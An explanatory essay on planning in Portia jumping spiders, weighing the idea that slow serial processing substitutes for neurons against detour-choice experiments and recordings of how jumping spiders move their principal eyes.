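# Planning in Portia jumping spiders, and whether thinking time can stand in for neurons

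## Portia and the idea of trading time for neurons

*Portia* is a genus of about 20 species of jumping spider that live in Africa, Asia and Australia and prey mainly on other spiders. They are no bigger than a thumbnail, and their brains would fit on the head of a pin, but they hunt in a way that biologists associate with much larger animals. A *Portia* will stand and inspect a scene for a long time, set off towards its prey by a roundabout route, and keep to that route after the prey has gone out of sight. One popular explanation, the time-for-neurons hypothesis, is that a small brain matches a larger one on some tasks by taking more steps, one after another, with the same few neurons.

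Biologists noticed the behaviour by accident. In 1987 Robert Jackson and Stim Wilcox were in a rainforest in Queensland, Australia, to observe *Portia fimbriata*. According to Cross (2024) in *Comparative Cognition*, they released a female on a tree trunk below another spider's web and expected her to walk up to it. She turned one way, then another, and wandered off. They assumed they had lost her and packed their gear. When they looked at the tree again, she was on a vine above the web. She attached a line of silk to the vine, lowered herself slowly until she was level with the other spider, then swung in and killed it. She had not touched its web before then.

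Her route suited her prey, which, according to Knowable Magazine's *Spiders are much smarter than you think*, was an orb weaver of a species that defends itself by shaking its web hard enough to throw a jumping spider to the forest floor. Wilcox and Jackson (2002) also describe a similar hunt at the start of *Jumping Spider Tricksters*, where a *Portia* on a rock surface plucks at a web whose owner ignores it. In the rest of the scene, reprinted in Animalwise's *Portia, Queen of Spiders* (2011), the spider walks away from its prey and around a projection in the rock, losing sight of the web. About an hour later, it appears on an overhang above the web and descends on silk. This was probably a different animal, since the setting is a rock and not a tree.

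The 1987 observation is memorable but fairly weak evidence of planning, because Jackson and Wilcox saw the spider leave and arrive but not what she did in between. A spider that had wandered up the trunk, come upon the vine and noticed prey below would have looked much the same to them. But the observation did suggest an experiment, at a time when, as Cross recalls, people raised the topic of spider cognition only as a joke.

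### The hunter and its prey

Salticids are the jumping spiders, a family (Salticidae) of more than 5,000 species. Most catch insects in the open without a web. They find prey by sight. Two large forward-facing principal eyes see fine detail within a narrow field, and six secondary eyes mainly detect movement. In *Reading a Spider's Mind*, Jackson and Harland put the resolution of *Portia*'s principal eyes at about two minutes of arc, roughly six times finer than the sharpest-eyed insect's and six times coarser than a human's.

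*Portia* hunts in the open and builds its own webs, but it also walks into other spiders' webs to eat the resident, which is dangerous. Web spiders see poorly and sense their surroundings through the tension and movement of their silk, so they can detect an intruder that steps on the web. *'Eight-legged cats' and how they see* (Harland and Jackson, 2000) describes the web as almost literally a sense organ. Long-legged pholcid spiders wrap up and eat a *Portia* that brushes against one of their legs. Spitting spiders of the genus *Scytodes* are more dangerous still, since they specialise in catching jumping spiders.

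*Portia* deals with this partly by deceit. It plucks the web with its legs and palps (the short feelers beside the mouth) to imitate a trapped insect, varying the signal until the resident responds. It may imitate struggling prey to make a small resident rush over. For a large one, it makes only a faint disturbance, like a fruit fly touching a single strand, and the resident approaches slowly to investigate. Sometimes *Portia* shakes the whole web as a gust of wind would and advances while the vibrations hide its movement.

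Disguise also helps explain the slowness. Jackson and Wilcox, in American Scientist (1998), point out that a *Portia* looks like debris caught in a web. Its slow, halting gait adds to the resemblance. Simon Pollard, who has studied the genus alongside Jackson, told the NZ Herald that it walks "like a baby robot learning to walk". An animal that hunts in this way has good reason to be slow whatever the size of its brain, which makes it harder to infer its thinking speed from its behaviour.

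### Where the hypothesis came from

Jackson's laboratory had been describing the puzzle in computing terms for years. An early article in the New Zealand magazine NZSM compared the spider's instinctive tactics to separate sets of instructions on a computer and said that brain size, the "disk size", must limit how many would fit. The biologists had expected a handful of fixed tactics, one for each kind of prey, and kept finding more. That puzzle is about storage, which extra time does not increase, so it is separate from the idea that *Portia* gives up speed for its abilities. Popular accounts credit Harland and Jackson's 2000 review with the remark that these spiders seem to be rather slow thinkers, as one would expect of hunters whose brains are so much smaller than a mammal's.

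*Smarter than the average bug*, a *New Scientist* article by McCrone (2006), brought the idea of trading time for neurons to a wide public. It opens with a *Portia labiata* on a branch, facing a *Scytodes* and pausing "to have a think". By the spring of 2007, the magazine *Cabinet* (2007) had presented the puzzle without this explanation. According to *Cabinet*, a jumping spider has about 600,000 neurons, roughly half as many as a honeybee, yet its eyesight is on a par with a cat's and it can recognise images on a television screen.

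The version most people now repeat comes from the science fiction writer Peter Watts (2009), in a blog post titled *Iterating Towards Bethlehem*. Watts had just come across the *New Scientist* piece. He repeated the figure of 600,000 neurons, far above the tens of thousands that Cross cites for larger spiders, and asked how such an animal could do things that would challenge a mammal with seventy million. His answer was "by timesharing". In his account, the spider sits for as long as two hours, takes in the scene a fragment at a time, assembles the fragments into a plan, and then goes. "She emulates the brain she needs, a few percent at a time," he wrote. He compared this to a Turing machine, an imaginary device that can carry out any computation by making one small change at a time to a strip of paper tape. He also compared it to the Sinclair ZX-80, an early home computer whose screen went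 dark when its owner typed, because it could not run the display and the keyboard together.

Watts was more open about the weak evidence than many who have since cited him. He told readers to take the story with a grain of salt because he had found no report of the work in a scientific journal. A reader then pointed him to a paper by Michael Tarsitano and Jackson in *Animal Behaviour*. Watts added it to the post, but conceded in the comments that it was "purely behavioral", with none of the neurology that had appeared in *New Scientist*. The explanation of how the spiders' neurons produced the behavior therefore rested on a magazine article. Watts also wrongly described *Portia* as having "crude compound optics". Its principal eyes each have a single lens in front of a single retina, as Jackson and Harland describe.

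The idea spread further than the caveat. Anders Sandberg called *Portia* his new favourite clever arthropod in a message that BillK (2015) quoted on a mailing list in *Bees are clever!*. Sandberg gave it 600,000 neurons, "60% of a bee", and linked to the blog post.

### Three things that "serial" can mean

Suppose someone has lost their keys in a house with twelve rooms, and each room takes a minute to search. One person going from room to room needs up to twelve minutes. This is serial processing, doing the parts of a task one after another. Twelve people searching one room each need only a minute, which is parallel processing, doing the parts at the same time. The amount of searching is the same, but the lone searcher uses time in place of people and must also remember which rooms have been searched. A commenter under Watts's post raised the same objection about the spider, asking whether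 an animal that thinks in instalments would not need a great deal of memory for its unfinished work.

The word "serial" can mean three different things when applied to a spider, and Watts switches among them in his post without saying so.

Trading time for neurons can mean looking at a scene piece by piece. *Portia* has to do this because its fovea, the patch of the principal eye's retina that resolves fine detail, covers only about 2 degrees of the roughly 25 that the lens takes in. Six muscles sweep the fovea across the image. But this scanning results from the structure of the eye, and we can learn little from it about the brain. A person reading a page also moves a small region of sharp vision along the lines, despite having billions of neurons. Animals with far larger brains than *Portia*'s do not see everything sharply at once either, so Watts overstated the difference when he supposed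 that a cat or a mouse would take in the whole view in high resolution at a glance.

It can also mean running a step-by-step procedure, in which each step uses the result of the one before. Long division works this way, and the spider might choose a route this way too, by first finding the prey, then tracing the path that leads from it, then looking for where that path begins. A large brain could run such a procedure too. Watts seems to have had this sense in mind. When a commenter asked whether he thought the spider's brain was a serial machine, he replied that he meant the algorithms it was running more than the brain itself.

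The ZX-80 fits a third meaning, the reuse of the same neurons for different parts of a task. This is the only one of the three that would save neurons. If one group of cells evaluates the left-hand branch and then the right-hand branch, the animal needs one such group instead of two. Piece-by-piece looking involves some reuse of this kind, since the few hundred receptors in the fovea serve every part of the scene in turn, and so, presumably, do the cells that receive their signals. Watching a spider turn its eyes from object to object cannot show whether the cells that choose a route are also reused, because it reveals only the order in which the spider looks.

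### Four claims in one

The hypothesis sounds like a single idea, but it contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. *Portia* plans. It settles on a route before it sets off, and it does so from what it has seen.
2. It works in sequence, using the same neurons for one part of the task after another.
3. Its slowness comes from working in sequence.
4. A brain with more neurons would do the same task faster, by doing the parts in parallel.

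Most of the published work concerns planning. Jackson and Harland state flatly that *Portia* plans many of its detours by viewing the surroundings beforehand, and Cross holds that a spider must keep a representation of its prey (an internal state that stands in for the prey and guides behaviour) while the prey is out of sight. She also reports a rival school that explains this behaviour by the spider's body and surroundings, including its silk, and relies less on representations. Experiments that offer a spider a choice of routes can help decide between the two views. If the spider did not plan at all, there would be little left for the other claims to explain.

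The claim about sequence is harder to test because eye recordings can show that *Portia* looks at things in sequence, but not that it reuses neurons as the hypothesis requires. Showing that reuse would require measurements inside the brain.

Several other explanations compete with the third claim, and stealth is the most obvious. Harland and Jackson (2002), in *Influence of cues from the anterior medial eyes of virtual prey*, used computer-generated prey to study cryptic stalking, their term for the especially slow way *Portia fimbriata* approaches other salticids. It moves slowly, and freezes if the prey turns to face it, as a tactic against prey with good eyesight. Some of the hour in the story of the rock was also walking time. Comparison with other jumping spiders is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Ximena Nelson, who tests salticids on escape routes across water at the University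 of Canterbury, told Knowable Magazine that *Portia* sometimes needs several hours and usually takes far longer than the other jumping spiders she has tried. Those spiders also have tiny brains, so a shortage of neurons cannot alone explain *Portia*'s slowness. But Nelson also found that the longer a spider surveyed the routes, the more likely it was to pick a safe one. That fits the idea that the time goes into working something out, though a cautious spider might both look longer and choose better for reasons unrelated to processing in sequence.

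The natural way to test the last claim is to give a larger-brained animal the same problem and time it, but Watts offered no such measurement for his cat or his mouse. The larger-brained animal might not be faster, because choosing a route may partly consist of steps that have to be done in order. If each room in the house held a note naming the next room to search, twelve people would find the keys no sooner than one. The task may also need few neurons, in which case the spider is not using extra time to make up for a small brain. Cross mentions that *Portia* and human infants can attend to a similar number of objects at a time, a limit that seems not to depend on brain size.

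None of the four claims mentions phenomenal consciousness, the property of there being something it is like to be a creature. A commenter on the blog nevertheless raised the subject almost at once, asking whether there could be a sentience that moves at a slow crawl. Watts answered that, if only the flow of information matters, one could in theory build a very large, very slow mind out of hamster tubes and ping-pong balls. His answer depends on that assumption. Even if a spider planned its route slowly because it reused the same few neurons, it would remain open whether it experienced anything while doing so.

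## Choice experiments on detours

Of the four claims in the time-for-neurons hypothesis, the claim that *Portia* plans is the easiest to test from behavior alone. In most of the tests, a spider starts on a high place where it can see two routes, and only one leads to prey. It loses sight of the prey once it sets off. If it still takes the right route more often than chance would predict, it must have learned something while looking and remembered it on the way. The prey is usually a lure, a dead spider or insect that stays where the experimenter puts it.

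### Hill's intermediate goals

The simplest explanation of detours came from work on *Phidippus*, another genus of jumping spider. In *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, Hill (1979) studied these large spiders, which wait near the tops of plants and chase prey they see from there. A spider may have to walk a long way to reach a fly on the next stem, even when the fly is close in a straight line.

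Hill joined four upright wooden dowels with strips of heavy green paper. He put a spider on the structure, showed it a dead fly on the end of a hair, and recorded where it went once it had turned to face the fly. To reach the fly, the spider had to turn away from it and take a strip off to one side. Four spiders ran 38 to 41 trials each. Two females of one species took the right strip in all 81 of their trials, and always turned to face it before moving. A male and a female of another species took it in 69 of their 78 trials. Hill alternated between two mirror-image versions of the structure, so a spider could not succeed by learning to always turn the same way. But he had picked these spiders because they would chase a lure repeatedly, and they had plenty of practice, so the figures describe keen and experienced spiders.

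He also showed that *Phidippus* remembers where its prey is. When he removed the fly as soon as the spider had seen it, the spider still set off, but stopped on the way and turned to face where the fly had been. The angle of this turn allowed for the distance the spider had walked. In one series he switched off the light as the spider began to run, and it turned to the correct side in the dark.

Hill thought that these feats needed little insight. On a stem the spider can go only two ways, and it takes whichever brings it closer to an immediate target, such as the foot of a branch. He called that target a secondary objective. At each stop the spider faces the prey's remembered position again and picks another target. On this account it never has a whole route in its head, only the prey's position and the next target.

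### Routes that lead away from the prey

In its simplest form, Hill's account holds that a spider always heads for something that brings it nearer to its prey, so it should fail when the only route begins by leading away. Tarsitano and Jackson (1994) called such a route a reversed-route detour, and reported the first controlled evidence that jumping spiders can complete one. They tested *Portia fimbriata* and *Trite planiceps*, a New Zealand salticid that hunts insects on foot. Both species completed the detour, though *Trite* depended much more on seeing the prey move. When *Portia* reached the top of the first pole, it almost always turned to look at the lure, as if to check that it was still there. Because the lure was visible from that point, the experiment did not show how far the spider could get on memory alone.

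Three years later, Tarsitano and Jackson took the lure out of view in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (1997). ("Araneophagic" means spider-eating.) This is probably the paper a reader pointed out to Peter Watts. The spider started on top of a wooden cylinder 25 cm high, in the middle of a board a metre square that also held two aluminium rods. Each rod rose 15 cm from its foot, ran horizontally in two directions, rose again, ran on, and came down to a plastic dish. The routes ranged from 86 cm to 1.4 m, and the spider is about a centimetre long.

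Before each test, the experimenters picked one of the dishes at random and hung a lure just above it on a human hair. The lure was a dead spider about the size of *Portia*, soaked in alcohol and sprayed with adhesive to get rid of its smell. A hidden magnetic coil jiggled the lure until the test spider turned towards it. *Portia* could see the lure from the top of the cylinder, but once it climbed down, the rim of the dish hid the lure until the spider had covered 40 to 94 cm of rod and was climbing the second upright.

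There were three layouts, each with a mirror image, which made six "sub-procedures". In each, the lure could hang at the end of either rod, which made 12 set-ups. In some, the foot of the correct rod stood in the general direction of the lure. In others, it stood on the far side of the cylinder, so the spider had to walk away from the lure, or beyond the foot of the wrong rod, so the spider had to walk past that rod first. The layouts varied to test whether the spiders followed a simple rule, such as taking the nearest rod or always going clockwise.

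Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 laboratory-reared females that had no experience of detours and had not eaten for the previous ten days. They counted a spider as having made its choice when it first touched the upright at the start of either rod. Between tests they wiped the apparatus with acetone, because *Portia* leaves chemical traces on the silk it trails.

To test whether the lure guided the choice, Tarsitano and Jackson compared spiders that faced the same two rods with the lure at different ends. If the spiders had simply preferred one rod because it was nearer, thicker or on the left, both groups would have chosen it. In five of the six sub-procedures, the position of the lure made a statistically significant difference, and most spiders that chose went to the rod that led to it. The exception was one version of the second layout, in which very few spiders touched either rod when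 the lure hung at the end of the reversed route. The mirror image of that version did give a significant result, so the geometry alone cannot be the reason. They attributed the exception to the small sample and had no explanation for why so few spiders chose.

Of the spiders that chose the correct rod, 35% gave up before they reached the dish, at a steady rate along the way. Another 21% reached the dish but did not attack, perhaps because the lure, a dead spider on a cork disc, was less convincing from close up. Spiders on the wrong rod gave up far more often, and almost half of them did so at the top of the first upright, where the lure was not visible on either route. Tarsitano and Jackson concluded that *Portia* can tell from the top of the first upright whether it has taken the right route, but said that they did not know how.

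The spiders may have used the kind of memory that Hill found in *Phidippus*. A spider that still knew where the prey was could look along the rod and see that it led somewhere else. But the spiders that chose wrongly may also have been less sure of the route, or less hungry, before they left the cylinder, and such spiders would probably quit sooner on any rod. Departures clustered at one place, which fits the idea that the spiders noticed a mistake there, but an unsure or less hungry spider might also be most likely to stop at the first bend.

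### The spiders that do not count

Tarsitano and Jackson excluded all 64 spiders tested between 11:00 and 15:00, because *Portia* is mostly active in the early morning and late afternoon and hardly any spiders made a choice around midday. They chose these hours after seeing the data, removing the least productive hour and then the next until the remaining hours no longer differed significantly. Choosing exclusions this way can bias results, but only 5 of the 64 spiders touched a rod, and adding them back changes none of the significance tests.

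They also excluded any test in which a spider stayed in its starting pit for half an hour or left the cylinder without scanning, which means standing in one place and turning its principal eyes from object to object. They retested these spiders up to four times a day for as long as four days, until the spiders scanned. So "tested once" means one test that counted, and some of the spiders had been on the apparatus before, though without reaching any prey. This exclusion matters more for the time-for-neurons hypothesis than for the question of choice, because spiders that left without scanning are the natural comparison for those that took their time. If the spiders that didn't scan had chosen at random, that would have been direct evidence that good choices depend on looking.

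After the test, Tarsitano and Jackson gave each Portia a live spider to hunt. As a third filter, they kept only the results of those that stalked it, reasoning that the others had not been hungry enough for their choices to be informative.

The largest group of spiders scanned, climbed down and then chose neither rod. Even in the best hour, late in the afternoon, fewer than half touched a rod, and most of the rest wandered around the board and walked off it. The proportion that chose varied a great deal between the 12 set-ups, but the proportion of choices that were correct did not. Tarsitano and Jackson inferred from this that *Portia* sets out only when it can make out the correct route with some minimum of confidence. That would be sophisticated, but a spider that lost interest on the way down, or lost track of the rods from the floor, would behave the same way.

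Because the results leave out the undecided spiders, they show that a *Portia* that commits itself to a route usually chooses the right one, but not that most *Portia* can solve the problem. Popular accounts tend to confuse these two claims. Leaving out the undecided spiders could have created the effect only if spiders heading for the wrong rod were more likely than others to stop before touching it. They would have had little reason to do that unless they could tell it was the wrong one.

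### Experiments with water

According to National Geographic (2016), Jackson and Fiona Cross, his colleague at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, were sure that *Portia* was not the only jumping spider that planned detours, but the other species they tested ignored the walkways and wandered off. To solve this, they surrounded the apparatus with water, which these spiders avoid.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016), the spider stands on a tower and can see two boxes, one holding prey, that are too far away to reach by jumping. The tower stands on a platform in a pan of water, and a separate winding walkway leads from the platform to each box. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) gives further details. The other box held pieces of leaf about the size of the prey, so a spider could not succeed just by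 heading for a box with something in it. (A later review, *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, describes that box as empty.) Once the spider had climbed down from the tower, the experimenters removed the prey and the leaves, so there was nothing left to see or smell. To reach the correct walkway, the spider had to walk directly away from where the prey had been, and sometimes past the start of the wrong walkway.

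All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. In total, 251 of 266 spiders (94%) chose correctly. Each spider had one trial and no training.

In their 2016 experiment, Cross and Jackson also discarded some trials, using much the same rules that they set out in full for a later experiment. A trial counted only if the spider spent at least ten minutes on top of the tower, looked at the important parts of the scene for at least four minutes in total, left the tower within an hour, and then took a fairly direct path to its choice. The experimenters had to judge where the spider was looking and whether it had strayed, and they do not describe any precaution against knowing which route was correct. Still, biased exclusions probably don't explain the result. In the later experiment, fewer than 20% of trials failed the rules. If the share was similar in 2016,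 they discarded at most 66 trials, and even if every one of those spiders had been about to choose wrongly, the success rate would still have been about 76%.

The experimenters counted only spiders that stayed on the tower for ten minutes or more, so they cannot tell whether a spider that took two minutes would have done worse.

In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), Cross and Jackson tested whether the spider takes a detour only when it has to. They used juveniles of *Portia africana*, an East African species, and lures made from a small spider that it hunts in the wild. A winding walkway began at the side of the platform. In half of the trials there was also a causeway, a broad strip that ran straight across the water to the prey. A low wall hid the lures as soon as the spider left the tower. In control trials, the spider saw brown leaf pieces instead of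 prey. The spider could also avoid the task by leaving by a low wall at the back, called the exit wall.

| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Went to the front edge, facing the prey | Went to the walkway | Left by the exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces | present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The spiders mostly took the direct path when there was one and the detour when there was not. None of the 49 control spiders took the walkway, so *Portia* does not go up a walkway merely because it is there.

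The numbers are less impressive than those of 2016, though. With no causeway, 22 of the 60 spiders that made a choice went to the water's edge nearest the prey, as an animal would if it simply headed for its target. Of the 38 that started along the walkway instead, only 12 reached the end, compared with 41 of the 49 that started across the causeway when there was one. Cross and Jackson write that the spiders seemed simply to follow the walkway once they had reached it, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Their definition of finishing was strict, excluding any spider that turned back for more than 30 seconds, but the same rule applied on the causeway. The experiment provides good evidence that the spiders made a choice on the tower, but much weaker evidence that they carried a plan through to the end.

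The same paper describes an earlier study in which *Portia* chose between approaching the spitting spider *Scytodes* directly and taking a safer detour. A *Scytodes* female carrying eggs holds them in her jaws and must drop them before she can spit. *Portia* usually walked straight up to females with eggs and went round behind those without. The prey stayed in view throughout, so the study tests judgement of danger more than memory.

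### Distance, danger and other species

Ximena Nelson's group works at the same university as Jackson and Cross, but its results are less favorable to the spiders. In *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders*, Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and Nelson offered spiders four routes instead of two. Two routes were short and two were long. One route of each length led to a dead fly on a jiggling wire, and the other led to a jiggling wire with only a disc of cork. All four ends were equally far from the starting point, and the spider could see them only from there. The best choice was the short route with the fly.

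They tested 53 *Trite planiceps*, the species that had managed reversed routes in 1994, and 63 *Marpissa marina*, which lives on rocky shores. *Trite* preferred short routes, which 44 of the 53 took, but it did not reliably prefer routes that led to a fly. Of those 44 spiders, 24 took the short route to a fly and 20 took the short route to nothing. *Marpissa* showed no significant preferences, and only 25 of the 63 finished the route they had started.

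*Marpissa* also spent longer looking. Its longest inspection lasted 32 minutes, against 16 for *Trite*, but it still chose no better than chance, so a slow spider is not necessarily working something out. The *Marpissa* that turned towards the ends of the routes more often were more likely to finish, so the kind of looking may matter more than the time it takes. Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues suspected that the task was too demanding once the fly was out of sight. They also checked each spider for three signs of a planned detour: a clear heading before departure, a final choice that matched it, and turns towards the goal on the way. Only 15 of the 116 spiders showed all three. Michael Tarsitano had found *Portia* more consistent in a 2006 study, where 19 spiders went to the side they had last faced and 7 changed sides.

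*Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks* (Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and colleagues, 2019) tested how *Portia fimbriata* and *Trite* escaped a stressful situation by routes that differed in length and risk. *Portia* was more likely to choose the shortest and easiest route, while *Trite* decided and escaped faster. Some spiders, and a larger share of the *Portia*, found shortcuts the experimenters had not intended. The difference between the species looks like a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it may come from how each species lives. Aguilar Argüello's doctoral thesis, *Spatial abilities in jumping spiders*, compares three species by habitat, from the flat shore of *Marpissa* through the flax bushes of *Trite* to the rainforest of *Portia*. It finds tentative support for the idea that species from more complex habitats navigate better. The caution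 is justified, because the comparison covers only three species, which also differ in ancestry and diet.

According to Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues, Carducci and Jakob found in 2000 that another salticid, *Phidippus audax*, failed on reversed routes. Hill's simple account may therefore be correct for *Phidippus*, the genus he studied. In a conference abstract published by the Denver Museum of Nature & Science (2016), Cole Gilbert and Madeleine Perkins of Cornell University report giving several *Phidippus* species a choice between two paths to prey. The spiders had no preference when the paths differed by 15% in length, but they became more likely to take the shorter one as the difference grew towards 75%. When the paths were equally long, most spiders took the one that ended above the prey, from which they could jump down on it.

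These studies show that spatial choice is not special to *Portia*, but none of them repeats the test that matters most here, which offers *Portia* one route that leads to hidden prey and one that does not. No laboratory without ties to Jackson appears to have published such a replication. He is an author of the experiments of 1994, 1997, 2016 and 2019. *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions* (Cross and Jackson, 2021) extends the claim to *Evarcha culicivora*, an East African salticid outside *Portia*'s subfamily that hunts mosquitoes carrying blood. This spider chose detours according to whether they led to prey it liked more or less, and smell affected its motivation and attention. The central findings do not look fragile, since a 94% success rate is hard to produce by accident, but they depend on one group's apparatus and its judgement of which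 trials to count.

### Whether to call it planning

In 1997 Tarsitano and Jackson wrote mainly of spiders that "choose" and "discriminate", but a 2016 paper had "planned detours" in its title. Cross and colleagues argue for the stronger word, "planned", using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scheme of four imaginary creatures. A Darwinian creature inherits solutions produced by natural selection. A Skinnerian creature finds its own by trying things and repeating what works. A Popperian creature works out a solution before it acts, so it can avoid a mistake without first making it. A Gregorian creature also uses mental tools that others have made, above all language. Cross and colleagues see no sharp boundaries between the types, but they place *Portia* among the Popperian creatures because it picks a route on the tower and follows it without seeing the prey, which they say requires an internal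 representation of the problem.

Associative learning, the Skinnerian option, explains the least. The spiders were new to the apparatus and had one scored trial each, and in the water experiments they never reached the prey, so they had no reward to learn from. Learning may have contributed to Hill's results, since his spiders ran about 40 trials each, and to Aguilar-Argüello's, since those spiders were caught in the wild. Learning cannot explain why naive *Portia* go to the correct rod the first time, unless they learned something very general about climbing while growing up.

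An inherited rule is a better explanation, depending on the rule. The 1997 set-ups exclude rules such as going to the nearest rod, going clockwise, or taking the rod on the same side as the prey. But Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia*'s ability is innate, since it appears without experience, and add that innate does not mean inflexible. That seems right, because no ancestor of these spiders ever encountered a bent aluminium rod. The spiders cannot have inherited the answer to this particular problem, but they could have inherited a procedure for finding it. If they did, the boundary between a Darwinian creature and a Popperian one becomes hard to draw.

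Hill's idea that spiders head for intermediate objects explains forward routes and why the 22 spiders walked to the water's edge. If the intermediate object has to be nearer to the prey, reversed routes refute the idea for *Portia*. If it can be any object that connects to the prey, the idea is still possible, but it doesn't explain how the spider knows which objects connect to each other.

Following visible lines would explain that. The spider would look at the prey, follow the rod or walkway back from it with its eyes to the ground, and then walk to that spot. This would produce the right choice in every 1997 set-up, including those where the correct route leads away from the prey or past the wrong rod. *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata* (Tarsitano and Andrew, 1999) reports that *Portia* avoids a route with a gap, which also fits line-following. The spider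 would need to remember very little, perhaps only which of two poles to go to, and it could watch that pole for much of the way. Line-following alone does not explain why spiders on the wrong rod gave up at the top of the first upright. To do that, they would also need to remember where the prey was, as *Phidippus* does.

Cross and Jackson dismiss both the idea that *Portia* makes up for a small brain with simple rules and the view that a spider's surroundings can replace its internal representations. Yet *Extended spider cognition*, the paper they cite for the second view, credits *Portia* with a specialised use of working memory (information held briefly for the current task) and describes spiders that "behave as if planning routes in advance". Both sides accept that the spider remembers something, but they differ over how much of the route it represents internally.

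Whether *Portia* plans therefore depends on what "planning" means. The experiments of 1997 and 2016 are good evidence that it plans in the sense of settling on a route in advance, which is all that the hypothesis requires. The choice experiments do not show that it imagines two journeys and compares how they would turn out, because a spider that traced one line and remembered where it ended would do equally well. The best hint that *Portia* compares routes is its preference for shorter and safer escape routes, since following a line to its end does not tell an animal which of two complete routes is better. But even this preference might have a simpler explanation, if a longer route takes the eyes longer to follow.

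## Recordings of where jumping spiders look

The choice experiments record where a spider goes, but to learn how it chooses a route, biologists need to know where it looks before it leaves, and in what order. Jumping spiders suit this work because the part of the eye that sees detail moves inside the head, and an instrument can track it.

### Eight eyes with different jobs

A human eye sees detail in the middle of its view, detects movement at the edge, and works in both bright and dim light. *A road map of jumping spider behavior* (Nelson, 2023) explains why an eye half a millimetre across cannot do all of this well. Seeing detail requires narrow, tightly packed receptors, but narrow receptors catch little light. Jumping spiders get around this by using different eyes for different tasks.

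The six secondary eyes have fixed retinas and together cover almost the full circle around the spider. The two that matter most here, the anterior lateral eyes, face forwards on either side of the principal eyes, so the spider sees what is ahead with both kinds of eye. Nelson says the larger secondary eyes also see fairly sharp images, so it is a mistake to describe the secondary eyes as mere motion detectors, as people often do.

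Each principal eye is a long tube with a fixed lens at the front of the head and a retina at the far end. A small pit just in front of the retina spreads the light and magnifies the image, like the eyepiece of a Galilean telescope. According to Nelson, the best jumping spider eyes can separate two points 0.12 mm apart at a distance of 20 cm. This resolution comes with a field of view only 3 to 5 degrees wide. Muscles attached to the tube compensate by rotating the retina and moving it up to 35 degrees sideways and up and down. The lens stays still, so the spider can look around without moving its face.

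Nelson compares the spider's vision to standing outdoors in dim moonlight with a torch. Rough grey shapes are visible on every side, but detail and colour appear only where the beam falls. She adds that the spider presumably has to remember the details it has seen in order to act on them.

Each retina is shaped like a thin, upright boomerang. In *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, Lewicki, Olshausen and colleagues (2014) treat it as a one-dimensional strip that the spider sweeps across the scene. Unlike a human eye, which takes in a small round patch each time it pauses, a jumping spider's eye has to keep moving to see even one small object whole.

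### Land's ophthalmoscope

Mike Land, an English biologist at Berkeley in the 1960s, recorded these movements with an instrument he built himself. *One small leap for the jumping spider but a giant step* (Jackson and Harland, 2009) describes his method. Land looked through the spider's lens at its retina while the spider looked at simple shapes against a bright background. As the retina moved, he turned a pair of knobs to keep a marker centred on it, and a plotter drew the path.

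Land published the results in 1969 and sorted the movements into four kinds. Sometimes the retinas wandered over the scene, apparently at random. Sometimes they jumped quickly to something new, a movement called a saccade. If the object moved, they followed it. The most elaborate movement usually came after a saccade to a new object, when the retinas swung from side to side while slowly rotating. Land called this "scanning", a narrower sense of the word than in the detour experiments. He measured one swing at a second or two, and one rotation, through about 50 degrees, at 5 to 15 seconds.

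Land thought that the spider used the rotation to find lines. When the strip of receptors crosses an edge parallel to it, many receptors register the change together. Otherwise, they register it one after another. By rotating the strip and sweeping it again, the spider could test for lines at one angle after the next. Finding lines would help a jumping spider detect legs. Experiments that Oskar Drees published in 1952 suggested that a jumping spider courts or threatens a shape with legs at a particular angle to the body, and attacks most other things of the same size.

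If Land was right, this is probably the clearest case in a jumping spider of extra time making up for fewer neurons. A cat's visual cortex has separate cells for lines at different angles in each part of the view, and all of them work at once. The spider would use one strip for every angle and place, and so would take several seconds per object. This would explain how it recognises shapes with fewer neurons, but it would not follow that it chooses routes in the same way.

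The idea is also still a hypothesis. Jackson and Harland consider it the most elegant and best-supported proposal for what the moving retinas do. But Hill (2022) warns in *Neurobiology and vision of jumping spiders* that readers easily mistake assumptions about the principal eyes for observations. He thinks knowledge of how these eyes work has not gone far beyond the questions Land raised.

Jackson remembers Land remarking at Berkeley that watching a jumping spider scan feels almost like watching it think. Talk of animals thinking was taboo at the time, so it was easy to take the remark as a joke. Recordings of the retina show which information the spider is collecting. It is harder to find out what the spider does with that information, because a spider that looked at every part of a scene in a sensible order could still choose its route by a very simple rule.

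### How the other eyes steer the gaze

Elizabeth Jakob's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied how the spider aims this narrow field of view, using a modern version of Land's instrument. The researchers attach a small brush to the spider's back with wax and hold the spider in front of a video display. They shine infrared light through the body wall onto the retinas, film the retinas as they move, and overlay their path on the video the spider was watching.

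In *Lateral eyes direct principal eyes as jumping spiders track objects* (2018), Jakob, Long and colleagues covered the anterior lateral eyes of some spiders. These spiders' principal eyes still scanned stationary objects but no longer followed moving discs smoothly. The spider therefore needs these secondary eyes to keep a moving target in view, but not to examine a still one. A detour experiment involves both tasks. The lure jiggles until the spider, using its secondary eyes, turns towards it. The spider then inspects the rods and walkways, which do not move.

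Whether a jumping spider turns its gaze to something its secondary eyes detect depends partly on what it is already looking at. In *Attention and distraction in the modular visual system of a jumping spider*, Bruce, Daye and colleagues (2021) showed *Phidippus audax* females one picture, then made a second appear where only the anterior lateral eyes could see it. In the first experiment, 16 spiders looked at the silhouette of a cricket, a black oval with the same number of pixels, or a blank screen. When another oval appeared to one side, they turned their gaze to it less often if they were looking at the cricket than if the screen was blank. Looking at the central oval did not have this effect.

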